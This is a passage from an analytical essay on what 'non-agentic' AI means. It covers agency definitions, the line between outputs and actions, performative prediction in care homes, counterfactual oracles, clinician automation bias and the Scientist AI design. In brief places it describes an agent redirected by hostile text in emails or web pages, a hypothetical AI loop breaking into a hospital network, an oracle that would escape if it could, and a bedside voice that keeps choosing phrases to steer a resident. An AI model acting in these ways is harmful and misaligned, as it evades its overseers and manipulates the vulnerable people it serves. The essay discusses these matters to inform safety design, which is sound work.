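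Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, uses a different set of four properties. An agentic system is persistent, meaning it runs for extended periods and accumulates experience that influences its later actions. It is autonomous, which for Foster means that it decides when to act instead of only answering requests. (This is initiative, which a system can show while still asking a person to confirm each step.) It is also goal-directed, and it works in an open environment, where nobody has supplied a complete model of what the tools do or which observations matter.

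Only goal-directedness appears by name in both lists, and some systems meet one list but not the other. The loop that books a week in Lisbon starts when the user asks. It plans the trip, buys the tickets and then, in a simple version, retains nothing. It has all of Chan and colleagues' properties, but by Foster's standard it lacks persistence and initiative.

Foster also concedes that some older software has some or all of his four properties. Automated trading programs pursue profit in open markets, and a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a specified state, runs continuously and corrects faults unprompted. He excludes both because people wrote their strategies in advance. His working definition gives an agent four components, which are a goal (G), a policy generator (Π), a memory (M) and an interface to the environment (E). A policy is a rule for what to do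 in each situation, and Foster requires an agent to produce its own while running. A stateless language model doesn't meet the definition because it has no memory and pursues no goal from one interaction to the next. The scaffold can store that memory in an ordinary file, so here too the classification depends on whether the unit is the model alone or the model with its scaffold.

Foster calls his definition "deliberately restrictive", which suits his purpose of finding out what is new for computer science. Using it to define non-agentic systems gives a very permissive result, because a program that trades shares without supervision would count as non-agentic.

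### Putting "not" in front of a list

Let U, D, G and P stand for underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning, and suppose for now that a system either has each one or lacks it. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible profiles. If an agent needs all four, then

agentic = U and D and G and P,

and the negation is

non-agentic = not U, or not D, or not G, or not P.

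Lacking any single property is enough, so 15 of the 16 profiles are non-agentic. If any one property makes an agent, "and" and "or" change places. A non-agentic system must then lack all four, and only one profile does. Intermediate rules are possible too. If an agent needs at least k of n properties, the non-agentic profiles are those with fewer than k, and their number is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k − 1),

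where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i properties out of n. With four properties this gives the following results.

| An agent needs | Agentic profiles | Non-agentic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 15 | 1 |
| At least two | 11 | 5 |
| At least three | 5 | 11 |
| All four | 1 | 15 |

These counts of profiles do not measure how many real products fall on either side. Some profiles may not be possible, because it is hard to see how a system could make and execute long-term plans without acting as if it had an objective. Removing the four profiles with P but not G leaves 12. Of these, 11 are non-agentic under the strictest rule for agents and one is non-agentic under the loosest.

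The thermostat has two of the properties. It switches the heating on directly, and it acts as if it were pursuing 20 degrees. The rota product that edits the schedule plausibly has three. It is given the aim of preventing falls without instructions for each night, it changes the rota itself, and it keeps working towards that aim, but it doesn't plan beyond the present night. The loop that breaks into a hospital network has all four. A rule of "at least three" would therefore count the rota product and the loop as agents, but not the thermostat. A rule of "all four" would make the rota product non-agentic too, although it moves staff between rooms without asking anyone.

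Counting has its own weakness, because it treats the properties as interchangeable. An assistant that writes a detailed plan for entering the network, but leaves a person to carry it out, has three of the four properties, as does the rota product. But the assistant lacks directness of impact, while the rota product lacks long-term planning. A buyer who mainly wants to prevent unsupervised changes should specify that directness of impact must be absent.

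Lists also tend to grow. Each further requirement for being an agent enlarges the non-agentic class, even if it makes the definition look more precise. Bengio requires three ingredients for dangerous agency, which leaves 7 of 8 profiles outside it. Five required properties would leave out 31 of 32. Osmond and Jego unintentionally illustrate the problem with a proposed definition that combines the documentation of six AI companies. Under this definition, an agentic system pursues goals through multi-step actions while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, a system that breaks through its guardrails no longer meets the definition. That wording may suit a description of a well-made product, but classing everything else as non-agentic would include the systems that worry people most.

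Elsewhere in the paper, they do warn that reserving "agentic" for more elaborate systems creates a safe harbour for a single model that plans and executes multi-step actions without persistence. A supplier could use it by erasing the model's memory after each task and calling the product non-agentic.

### When the properties come in degrees

Most of these properties are matters of degree. Casper and colleagues ask for a combination of the four "to some significant degree", a condition loose enough to fit almost any modern assistant. In practice, they excluded systems that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 chat assistant that could hold an open-ended conversation and search the web. A reader can apply that test quickly, but must remember what ChatGPT-4o could do in 2024.

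Staufer and colleagues replaced the comparison with cut-offs. To qualify, a system must have autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. Goal complexity requires the system to accept a high-level task and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. Environmental interaction requires write access (permission to change things on a computer) and the ability to choose among tools. Generality requires the system to handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

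An outsider can check most of these criteria more easily than "significant degree", but they would be a poor test of harmlessness. Looking up a bank balance and sending a payment takes only two calls. The rota product fails the criteria because it does one narrow job and has no tools to choose among, however many visits it moves. These exclusions suit the index's purpose, which was to document widely used, general-purpose products with a large potential impact, but a system's absence from the index is no evidence that the system is non-agentic.

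When properties come in degrees, the method of combining them matters as much as the cut-offs. Suppose two imaginary systems are scored from 0 to 1 on U, D, G and P. The first scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the second scores 0.5 on everything. If an agent needs at least 0.4 on every property, only the second system is an agent. If an agent needs an average of at least 0.6, only the first is, because its high scores make up for the low one and bring its average to 0.725. Nobody has a unit for goal-directedness, so such scores would mostly be judgements presented as measurements. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, plot autonomy, goal complexity, environmental complexity and adaptability on the axes of a chart and openly call the result a qualitative assessment.

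Treating agency as a matter of degree also leaves a middle range between highly agentic and non-agentic systems. "Not highly agentic" covers every system below a high cut-off, including those just below it, but most buyers would expect "non-agentic" to mean that a system has little or no agency. A definition can meet that expectation by setting a second, much lower limit. If a non-agentic system must score below 0.2 on every property, neither of the imaginary systems qualifies. The definition can leave systems between the two limits unclassified or give them their own name.

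Foster's continuum shows how wide the non-agentic region can be. It runs from a fixed procedure, through a policy with adjustable settings and then a planner, to an open-ended policy generator, and he applies the word "agency" to the far end. Remote Agent, spacecraft software that made plans in response to goals and changing conditions a quarter of a century ago, is a planner. It therefore falls short of agency on this continuum, even though it is two of the three steps beyond a fixed procedure.

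### Five roles for the user

The best-developed scale of autonomy ranks agents by the user's role. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. At their five levels, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, in order of increasing agent autonomy.

To show that the level is a design decision, they give the same model the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report. At level 2 the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user about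 preferences and sources. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way to take direct control. At level 4 the user is an approver and has still less to do, and at level 5 the user is an observer who mainly watches.

The scale has no level 0 and grades systems that Feng and colleagues already consider agents, so "level 1" on a data sheet does not mean non-agentic. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they understand as the capacity to form and carry out an intention, using "intention" loosely enough to apply to software. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A specification that limits only one of these properties leaves the other unrestricted.

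Staufer and colleagues set their minimum for autonomy at level 2, a requirement they describe as operating "with minimal human oversight". Yet according to Feng and colleagues, the user and the agent communicate most often at level 2. An agent can therefore enter the index even if a person works closely with it, so close human involvement does not by itself make a product non-agentic under this threshold.

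Osmond and Jego reject levels of autonomy. They define autonomy as a structural change, from running a model once to running it in a continuous loop in which it reasons, acts and observes the result. They are right that a loop is either present or absent, and an inspector can find it in the code. But in Feng and colleagues' example, the user moves from doing the work to watching it while the model and tools stay the same. A nurse would notice that difference even if the code hardly changed. A specification needs to record both whether the product contains a loop and where the loop waits for a person. In version C of the fall-risk system, the nurse appears to be an approver but acts as an observer on a busy night.

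The limits in a specification should also hold in practice. Osmond and Jego maintain that the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and the tools an agent can use strictly limit what it does. Foster gives a reason to doubt that the prompt does this. An agent interprets web pages and emails with the same machinery it uses for its instructions, so hostile text in a page or email can redirect it. Withholding permission to edit the rota is therefore a firmer limit than telling the model not to edit it.

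### Official definitions in 2026

Government and international definitions of AI are little help in defining non-agentic systems. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not define agentic AI. Osmond and Jego report that it covers any machine-based system that is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that influence physical or virtual environments. The OECD's definition of an AI system and the one in the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards institute, are nearly the same. All three definitions cover both a pure predictor and a tool-using loop. "Varying levels" means that autonomy differs between systems, but it does not set a level below which a system stops being an agent.

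The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) collects the features that existing definitions mention most often and maps them to the organisation's definition of an AI system. An accompanying post, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect official views, separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI". An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy to achieve specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up complex work and operate for longer with little supervision. According to Osmond and Jego, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, draws a similar line. They object that one model with tools and a goal is already agentic. The distinction also makes "non-agentic" an awkward label, because a single model working in a loop to break into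 a hospital network would be both an AI agent and non-agentic AI.

Singapore's guidance specifically for agents, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), had reached version 1.5 by May. The announcement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), contrasts agents with "traditional and generative AI". Agents can reason and take actions on a user's behalf, such as updating a customer database or making a payment. This contrast is the closest the announcement comes to describing non-agentic AI, but it does not divide systems cleanly. Many agents contain a generative model, and some traditional software, such as Foster's trading programs, makes payments.

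In the United States, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent system more exactly, as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions". NIST asked about systems whose actions cause persistent changes outside themselves. That criterion would suit an inspector well because it focuses on what the product can alter. The requirement for a generative model is harder to justify outside the notice, because a rota product built on an older statistical method would fall outside the description even if it made the same changes to a rota.

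In its reply to NIST's notice, Anthropic (2026), the company that develops Claude, wrote that "AI agent" had no rigorous, settled definition yet and that this was in some ways a healthy sign. But the lack of a definition is a problem for someone who has to sign a contract. NIST uses the phrase "non-agentic AI" in the notice, in a question about how patching an agent differs from patching other systems, but does not define it. The closest it comes to a definition is a clause that excludes chatbots, and systems that look up documents before answering, if they are "not orchestrated to act autonomously". A supplier who advertises a product as "non-agentic in the NIST sense" could cite little more than that clause, which NIST wrote to limit the scope of the replies.

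## Telling an output from an action

Many proposals for non-agentic AI are based on a rule that the system may answer but not act. Applying the rule requires distinguishing outputs from actions. An output is whatever a system returns, before anyone or anything uses it. An action is a change in the world that the system selects and brings about, directly or through tools. The distinction is easy to make for a number in a file, but harder for a draft that a busy nurse approves with little scrutiny, or a voice that persuades a woman to go back to bed.

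### Five questions

An inspector can follow one output from whatever triggers it to whatever changes in the end, and ask five questions along the way.

1. Who starts the process? A nurse may ask for a score, or a timer or sensor may set the system off with no member of staff nearby.
2. Who selects among the options? If twelve measures could lower a resident's risk and the screen shows one, the software has done most of the selecting, even though the nurse can decline.
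3. Who carries the choice out? This may be a member of staff, a piece of scaffold, or the person the system is talking to.
4. Does the system observe the result? It does if what happened reaches its next input.
5. Does it then continue? A system that keeps going without a new request can make up for a first attempt that failed.

Engineers already have terms for part of this. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

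The questions about who selects and who carries out an action match the stages of selection and implementation. Observing the result matches information acquisition in the next round. The four stages describe a single pass from information to action, so they leave out who starts the pass and whether another follows. Conversely, none of the five questions covers analysis. A fall score can fully automate the gathering and analysis of information, but nothing in the building changes until somebody selects and carries out a measure.

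The table applies the questions to four outputs in the care home: version A's fall score, version B's single recommended measure, the line "MOVE room 12 FROM 02:00 TO 01:00" in the product that edits the rota, and version E's bedside voice.

| | Score | Recommendation | Command string | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts? | Nurse | Nurse | Timer | Pressure mat |
| Who selects? | Nurse | System proposes, nurse decides | System | System |
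| Who carries it out? | Nurse | Nurse | Scaffold | Resident |
| Does the system observe the result? | No | No | Yes, in the changed rota | Yes, through the mat |
| Does it continue? | No | No | Yes, every ten minutes | Yes, until she lies down |

A score is an output, and editing a rota is an action. An engineer can point to the line of scaffold code that turns a command string into an action. An inspector has to trace the text to wherever it ends up, because a string that goes only into a log file is an output but becomes a command once somebody installs a second program that reads the log and executes it.

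The other two columns are less settled. "Nurse decides" describes what the procedure allows, but a nurse may lack both the time and the information to decide. In the conversation, no software executes a command, but the resident acts on the words she receives, as the rota program does. Unlike the program, she can refuse, as long as she understands what is speaking to her.

A score in a file that nobody opens is harmless. Suppliers can argue more generally that an output is harmless until someone acts on it, but as an argument for safety this assumes that the output does not change the facts it describes and that whoever acts on it has really made a decision.

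### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes it harder for her to repay. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce what they call performative predictions, which influence the outcome they aim to predict. Medicine has many such predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that a forecast of an illness's severity influences the choice of treatment and therefore the patient's chance of survival. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that performativity occurs whenever a prediction concerns people. This is too strong, because a prediction in a file that nobody opens has no effect, but it is close to true for predictions that staff read.

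The problem is much older than machine learning. According to a later history with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought it invalidated all economic forecasts, because a forecast published with authority would change the economy it described. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon replied in 1954, showing that if the outcome varies continuously with the announcement, at least one announcement will come true. There may be several such announcements, and their consequences for the people concerned may be very different.

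In an invented example, a resident is unsteady after a hip operation, and a system gives the staff the probability p that she will lose the ability to walk within a year. If p is 0.5 or more, the staff move her in a wheelchair instead of walking with her, to spare her a fall. Her muscles weaken, and the true probability becomes 0.95. If p is below 0.5, they keep walking with her every day, and the true probability is 0.30.

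The system could announce either 0.95 or 0.30 and be correct, because the staff act on its announcement. They stop if it announces 0.95 and carry on if it announces 0.30. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes across many such residents would find no fault with either announcement.

Now suppose the developer scores the system by squared error, a standard measure. The outcome counts as 1 if she loses the ability to walk and 0 if she keeps it, and the error is the square of the difference between the outcome and p. When p is also the true probability, the expected error is

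p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The expected squared error is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the announcement 0.95 and 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, more than four times as much, for 0.30. The harmful answer gets the better score because putting her in a wheelchair makes the outcome nearly certain, and near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. Among a hundred residents like her, the supplier's accuracy figures would improve even though 95 would lose the ability to walk instead of 30.

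This can happen without anyone intending it and without the predictor understanding wheelchairs. A supplier might run one version in ten homes and a slightly more pessimistic version in ten others, then keep whichever had the lower error. The problem comes from scoring a predictor on outcomes that its own answers can affect. Consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of deployed outputs never reward, penalise or select the model, would remove that selection pressure.

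Perdomo and colleagues give the general form. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a model, D(θ) for the data that arises when people act on that model's predictions, and ℓ for the loss, meaning the measure of error. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = the expected value of ℓ(Z; θ), with cases Z drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary machine learning, the data stays fixed while the developer improves the model. Here θ appears twice because changing the model also changes the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produced gives the same model. In the invented example, both 0.30 and 0.95 are stable, but only 0.95 is optimal.

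Retraining therefore doesn't protect the resident. If the first version of the system predicts 0.40, the staff keep walking with residents like her, 30 per cent of them lose the ability to walk, and the retrained system predicts 0.30 from then on. If the first version predicts 0.60, the staff stop, 95 per cent lose the ability, and the system settles at 0.95. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model close to the optimal one under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data. The home's cut-off breaks that condition, since moving the prediction from 0.49 to 0.50 raises the true probability by 65 percentage points. Even where the theorem holds, "optimal" refers only to prediction error, which doesn't measure how many residents can still walk.

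Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that, under a statistical definition of accuracy, social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data. He also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. When several different predictions would each turn out accurate, a contract that requires only accuracy doesn't determine which future the residents get.

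Many predictions in care are made so that staff can prevent the predicted outcome. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses the example of patient monitoring in intensive care, where an alarm prompts staff to reduce the risk it reports. This causes a problem when the supplier retrains the model on the resulting records. Suppose that certain residents have a 70 per cent chance of falling, and that staff respond to any score of 0.5 or more with precautions that lower the risk to 10 per cent. The system gives a score of 0.70, the staff take precautions, and the new records show few falls. The retrained system gives a score of 0.10, the staff stop taking precautions, and the falls return. The next version gives a score of 0.70 again. Every second version therefore fails to warn staff, even though each one fits the latest records.

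### Two kinds of oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose the counterfactual oracle, a design meant to stop an oracle from being rewarded for the effects of its answers. On a small, random share of occasions, the answer is hidden from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

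Write E for an erasure, F for the quantity in question, o for the oracle's answer and S for a proper scoring rule, which is a measure that gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise.

The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best policy is to give the expected value of F assuming that nobody will see the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke model the oracle as a reward-maximising agent that would escape if any answer could get it out. Their design is thus a way to make an agent safe to question, and it would not make the system non-agentic under a definition based on goals.

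The method seems to work in the resident's case. When staff see no number, they keep walking with her, so training on the hidden answers leads the oracle to output 0.30, and reading that figure doesn't change what they do. But this good result depends on what staff do without advice. In a home where they use the wheelchair by default, the hidden answer is 0.95, and reading it reinforces that habit.

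The answer also describes a situation in which nobody reads it, so it is wrong in many situations where somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of its original value plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. If the network correctly predicted that a company would make 6 with the prediction unread, publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but stayed above zero for published ones. This may be an advantage for warnings. A nurse can use an estimate of the risk a resident would face if nobody intervened, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

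The practical limits are more serious in care. During an erasure, when the prediction is hidden from staff, the automatic system must still be able to find out the right answer. If someone asks whether a treatment will work, the answer is useful only if the treatment goes ahead even when the prediction is hidden. Staff must also not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then be predicting what happens when they read the second one's answer. In a care home, an erasure means calculating a real resident's risk and withholding it from the people looking after her. An ethics committee might accept this in a trial of a new score, as it accepts a control group, but it would be much harder to justify for a score that staff already rely on.

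Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts answers to a short list of messages that people consider safe. They warn against using it where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. The walking case is an example. The staff respond only to whether the number is above or below one half, so a system limited to "yes" and "no" would affect them in the same way.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to the counterfactual question of what would happen if the asker never learned the oracle's answer. Once she reads the answer, it describes a situation she is not in. Heitzig would rather ask what will happen after people have read the answer. Often several different probabilities would each prove correct if the oracle reported them, and he considers choosing among them an act. He accepts that an oracle influences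 people, since they consult it in order to be influenced, and tries to remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities.

The rule for the set is strict. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle has announced the set C. A reader may narrow C down to a smaller set C′ and act on that instead. Heitzig requires that

C = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C, including the empty set and C itself }.

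The answer must then contain every number that some way of reading it brings about, and no others. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which always exists. In simple cases, a program can find it by starting with f(∅), the probability when the oracle says nothing, and repeatedly adding the reactions to every part of the set so far until no new numbers appear.

For the resident whose staff keep walking with her when they hear nothing, f(∅) is 0.30. Announcing 0.30 produces 0.30 again, so the search stops and the answer is 0.30. In the home that uses wheelchairs by default, it stops at 0.95. Heitzig recognises that the smallest set can miss self-fulfilling answers far from the no-information baseline, and he offers an even-handed variant that must include all of them. Assuming that staff who hear two numbers act on the higher one, this variant gives { 0.30, 0.95 } in both homes. Staff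 can correctly infer from this answer that the outcome depends on how they respond, but on the same assumption they then stop walking with her. The resident is no better off than if the oracle had announced 0.95, even though the oracle has chosen nothing.

The even-handed answer can also be too wide to use. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks about her start-up's chance of success, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. Of these, the smallest answer contains only 0.1, while the even-handed answer runs from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better, so someone has to choose one in advance. It is also unclear how to estimate f properly, because we can only observe the outcome that follows the answer the oracle actually gives.

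In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, as Heitzig describes it, the scaffold could settle such ties by criteria that people write down beforehand and others can audit. One criterion is to choose the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm. This would select 0.30 for the resident, but it would also give the product an aim, although one that an inspector can read.

### When a person approves the advice

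These designs deal with how a system arrives at its answer. The defence that a person makes the decision depends on what the person does with that answer, which researchers have tested directly by giving doctors wrong advice. The tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny is called automation bias.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the recommendations were free of errors. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of each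 group consulted the model. Graders who did not know the physicians' groups scored their diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the top diagnosis alone was 90.5 per cent with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

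The trial compared physicians who got good advice with physicians who got partly bad advice, so it doesn't establish that the second group did worse than they would have done alone. Some of the gap may come from help that the second group missed. The model is old by now, but this matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and the trial tested the physicians. The trial is good evidence that neither training nor the freedom to ignore the system is enough to make a person's approval an effective check.

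How a system displays its advice also affects users' decisions. Karnofsky's ideal tool shows several high-scoring alternatives so that the user can choose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested a similar display with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from text and scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to no AI support, a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no support. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on whether the explanation was sound. The rate was 25 to 31 per cent with a single diagnosis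 and 30 per cent with step-by-step reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues counted radiologists as following the advice whenever their diagnosis matched the model's wrong one, though some would have made the same mistake unaided. The model also failed on a different number of cases in each format, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Even so, they cast doubt on the idea that showing alternatives returns the choice to the user.

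Citations can also mislead. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones almost five to one. In 48 decisions, the physician had first been right and the system was wrong. Physicians who saw no support in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 of these cases, but those who thought a source supported the system abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so the study can't separate the effect of the citation from that of a persuasive wrong answer. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers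 without the system.

Other results are more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, although the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. Time pressure did not change that rate but made the resulting errors larger. A trial in clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. The doctors had evidently not copied the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison does not show what they did when it was wrong.

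A designer can also strengthen the check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal is also an automated output, and a physician may come to trust a green light as readily as the original advice.

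Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out in 2000 that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A nurse who used to judge a patient's risk of falling now judges the software's risk score, often with less information than the software had. "The nurse decides" may then describe the procedure accurately but give a misleading picture of what happens on a night shift.

### When advice counts as action

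Advice should count as the system's action if the system chooses what happens and the person who carries it out has no realistic chance to refuse. To have that chance, the person needs enough time, some information that doesn't come from the system, permission to say no, and the mental capacity to do so. Care home staff may lack any of the first three, and a confused resident may lack the last.

People can accept most of a system's advice and still have a working chance to reject it. Drivers follow most of the turns that Google Maps suggests, but they still stop at a closed road. A buyer should therefore measure how often people reject wrong advice, which can be done before the system is installed. For version C, whose drafts take effect unless a nurse objects, the buyer could mix 50 bad drafts from old records into a simulated shift. Suppose the nurses reject 45 of them on a quiet shift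 but only 10 on a busy one. Version C then functions as an adviser on the quiet shift but is close to an autonomous system on the busy one, and the specification should classify it by its busy-shift result.

Someone has to decide which drafts are bad, and this is sometimes difficult. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation of sepsis treatment, used an independent panel of specialists to validate the recommendations it classed as unsafe, but acknowledged that these could still be called subjective. A buyer can avoid most of the difficulty by testing with obvious errors, because nurses who let those through are unlikely to catch subtle ones.

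Advice should also count as action if the system chooses its words for what they will make the listener do. The system is then selecting a change in the listener, even though she is free to refuse, just as a salesman acts on a customer who could have walked out. A printed leaflet may also persuade people, but it selects nothing, so the action is its writer's. The bedside voice of version E meets both conditions if it tries one phrase after another until the mat registers that the resident has lain down. A chat assistant that returns only text can meet the second condition, depending on how its developer trained it, and the five questions alone are not enough to tell whether it does.

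A score is the easiest case to classify until someone optimises it. In the home that stops walking with residents whose score reaches 0.5, the wheelchair was chosen by the people who wrote that rule, not by a predictor trained only on old records. The home is therefore responsible for the harmful decision, although the score was an ordinary output. But if the supplier keeps whichever version has the lowest error after staff have acted on its scores, the product's scores are selected partly for what they cause. A buyer should then treat them in the same way as the voice beside the bed.

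## Designing a predictor without goals

The five questions identify who starts a process and who carries it out, but not whether a system selects its words for their effect on the reader, which depends on how the developer built and trained it. LawZero's Scientist AI proposal is the most developed attempt to address this problem during building and training, by training a predictor whose answers are not selected for their effects. Bengio and colleagues set out the research plan in 2025, without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* followed in July 2026 with definitions, requirements and a theorem about the chance that training goes wrong.

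### Three pillars and a preference

In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues call affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence the three pillars of agency and treat each as a capacity for choice. Affordances determine how many actions a system can choose from, and intelligence determines how precisely it can direct them. Goal-directedness is a choice of what to value. Bengio and colleagues count an agent as goal-directed if, all else being equal, it favours one outcome in its environment over another. Chess programs have a goal in this sense because they favour a win over a loss.

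Their less obvious example is a classifier, a program that assigns cases to classes by giving each class a probability. If the developer trains it with log likelihood, a standard measure that rewards high probability on whatever actually happened, it has no preference. If the developer gives one class double weight, it does. Suppose that residents of a certain kind fall on 30 nights out of 100. Let q be the predicted probability of a fall and w the weight on nights with a fall. The average loss is

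−[0.30 × w × log q + 0.70 × log(1 − q)],

which is lowest at q = 0.30w / (0.30w + 0.70). With w = 1, the classifier learns to answer 0.30. With w = 2 it learns to answer 0.46, although the residents fall no more often than before.

A developer may have a good reason for the double weight, since missing a fall is worse than raising a false alarm. But the developer can get the same effect by leaving the classifier unweighted and lowering the alarm threshold. An alarm that sounds when the unweighted classifier reaches one third picks out the same residents as one that sounds when the weighted classifier reaches 0.50. With the lower threshold, the preference doesn't skew the classifier's estimate, and an inspector can read it in the scaffold code. Scientist AI likewise limits the predictor to estimating and puts every preference in code outside it.

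The example also shows how broad this definition is. It counts the weighted classifier as goal-directed because the weighting favors one kind of error over another, even though the classifier does nothing to make anyone fall. A buyer who took the definition literally would have to call many ordinary risk scores goal-directed.

Bengio and colleagues claim in one passage that removing any one pillar of agency is sufficient to mitigate "most categories" of loss-of-control risk, and in another that it eliminates agency altogether. The first claim is weaker and easier to defend, because each pillar is a matter of degree and a developer may only manage to weaken one. An intelligent system with goals and almost no affordances can still influence the people who read its answers. The plan therefore acts on two pillars for redundancy. It aims to eliminate goals, and it restricts affordances by allowing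 the system to return only its best estimate of a probability. It does not limit intelligence, because the predictor is meant to be very capable.

### Separating a claim from its truth

A text predictor learns from sentences as people wrote them, including pleas, lies and sales talk. Scientist AI would first rewrite each item in this material as either a factual observation or a communication act, a step called epistemic contextualisation. Factual observations are direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place.

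*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* illustrates this with the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. A record that the society made this statement is true, although the claim is false. Similarly, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" can be true or false. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The announcement is evidence that the company said so, but the predictor still has to estimate whether the product is safe.

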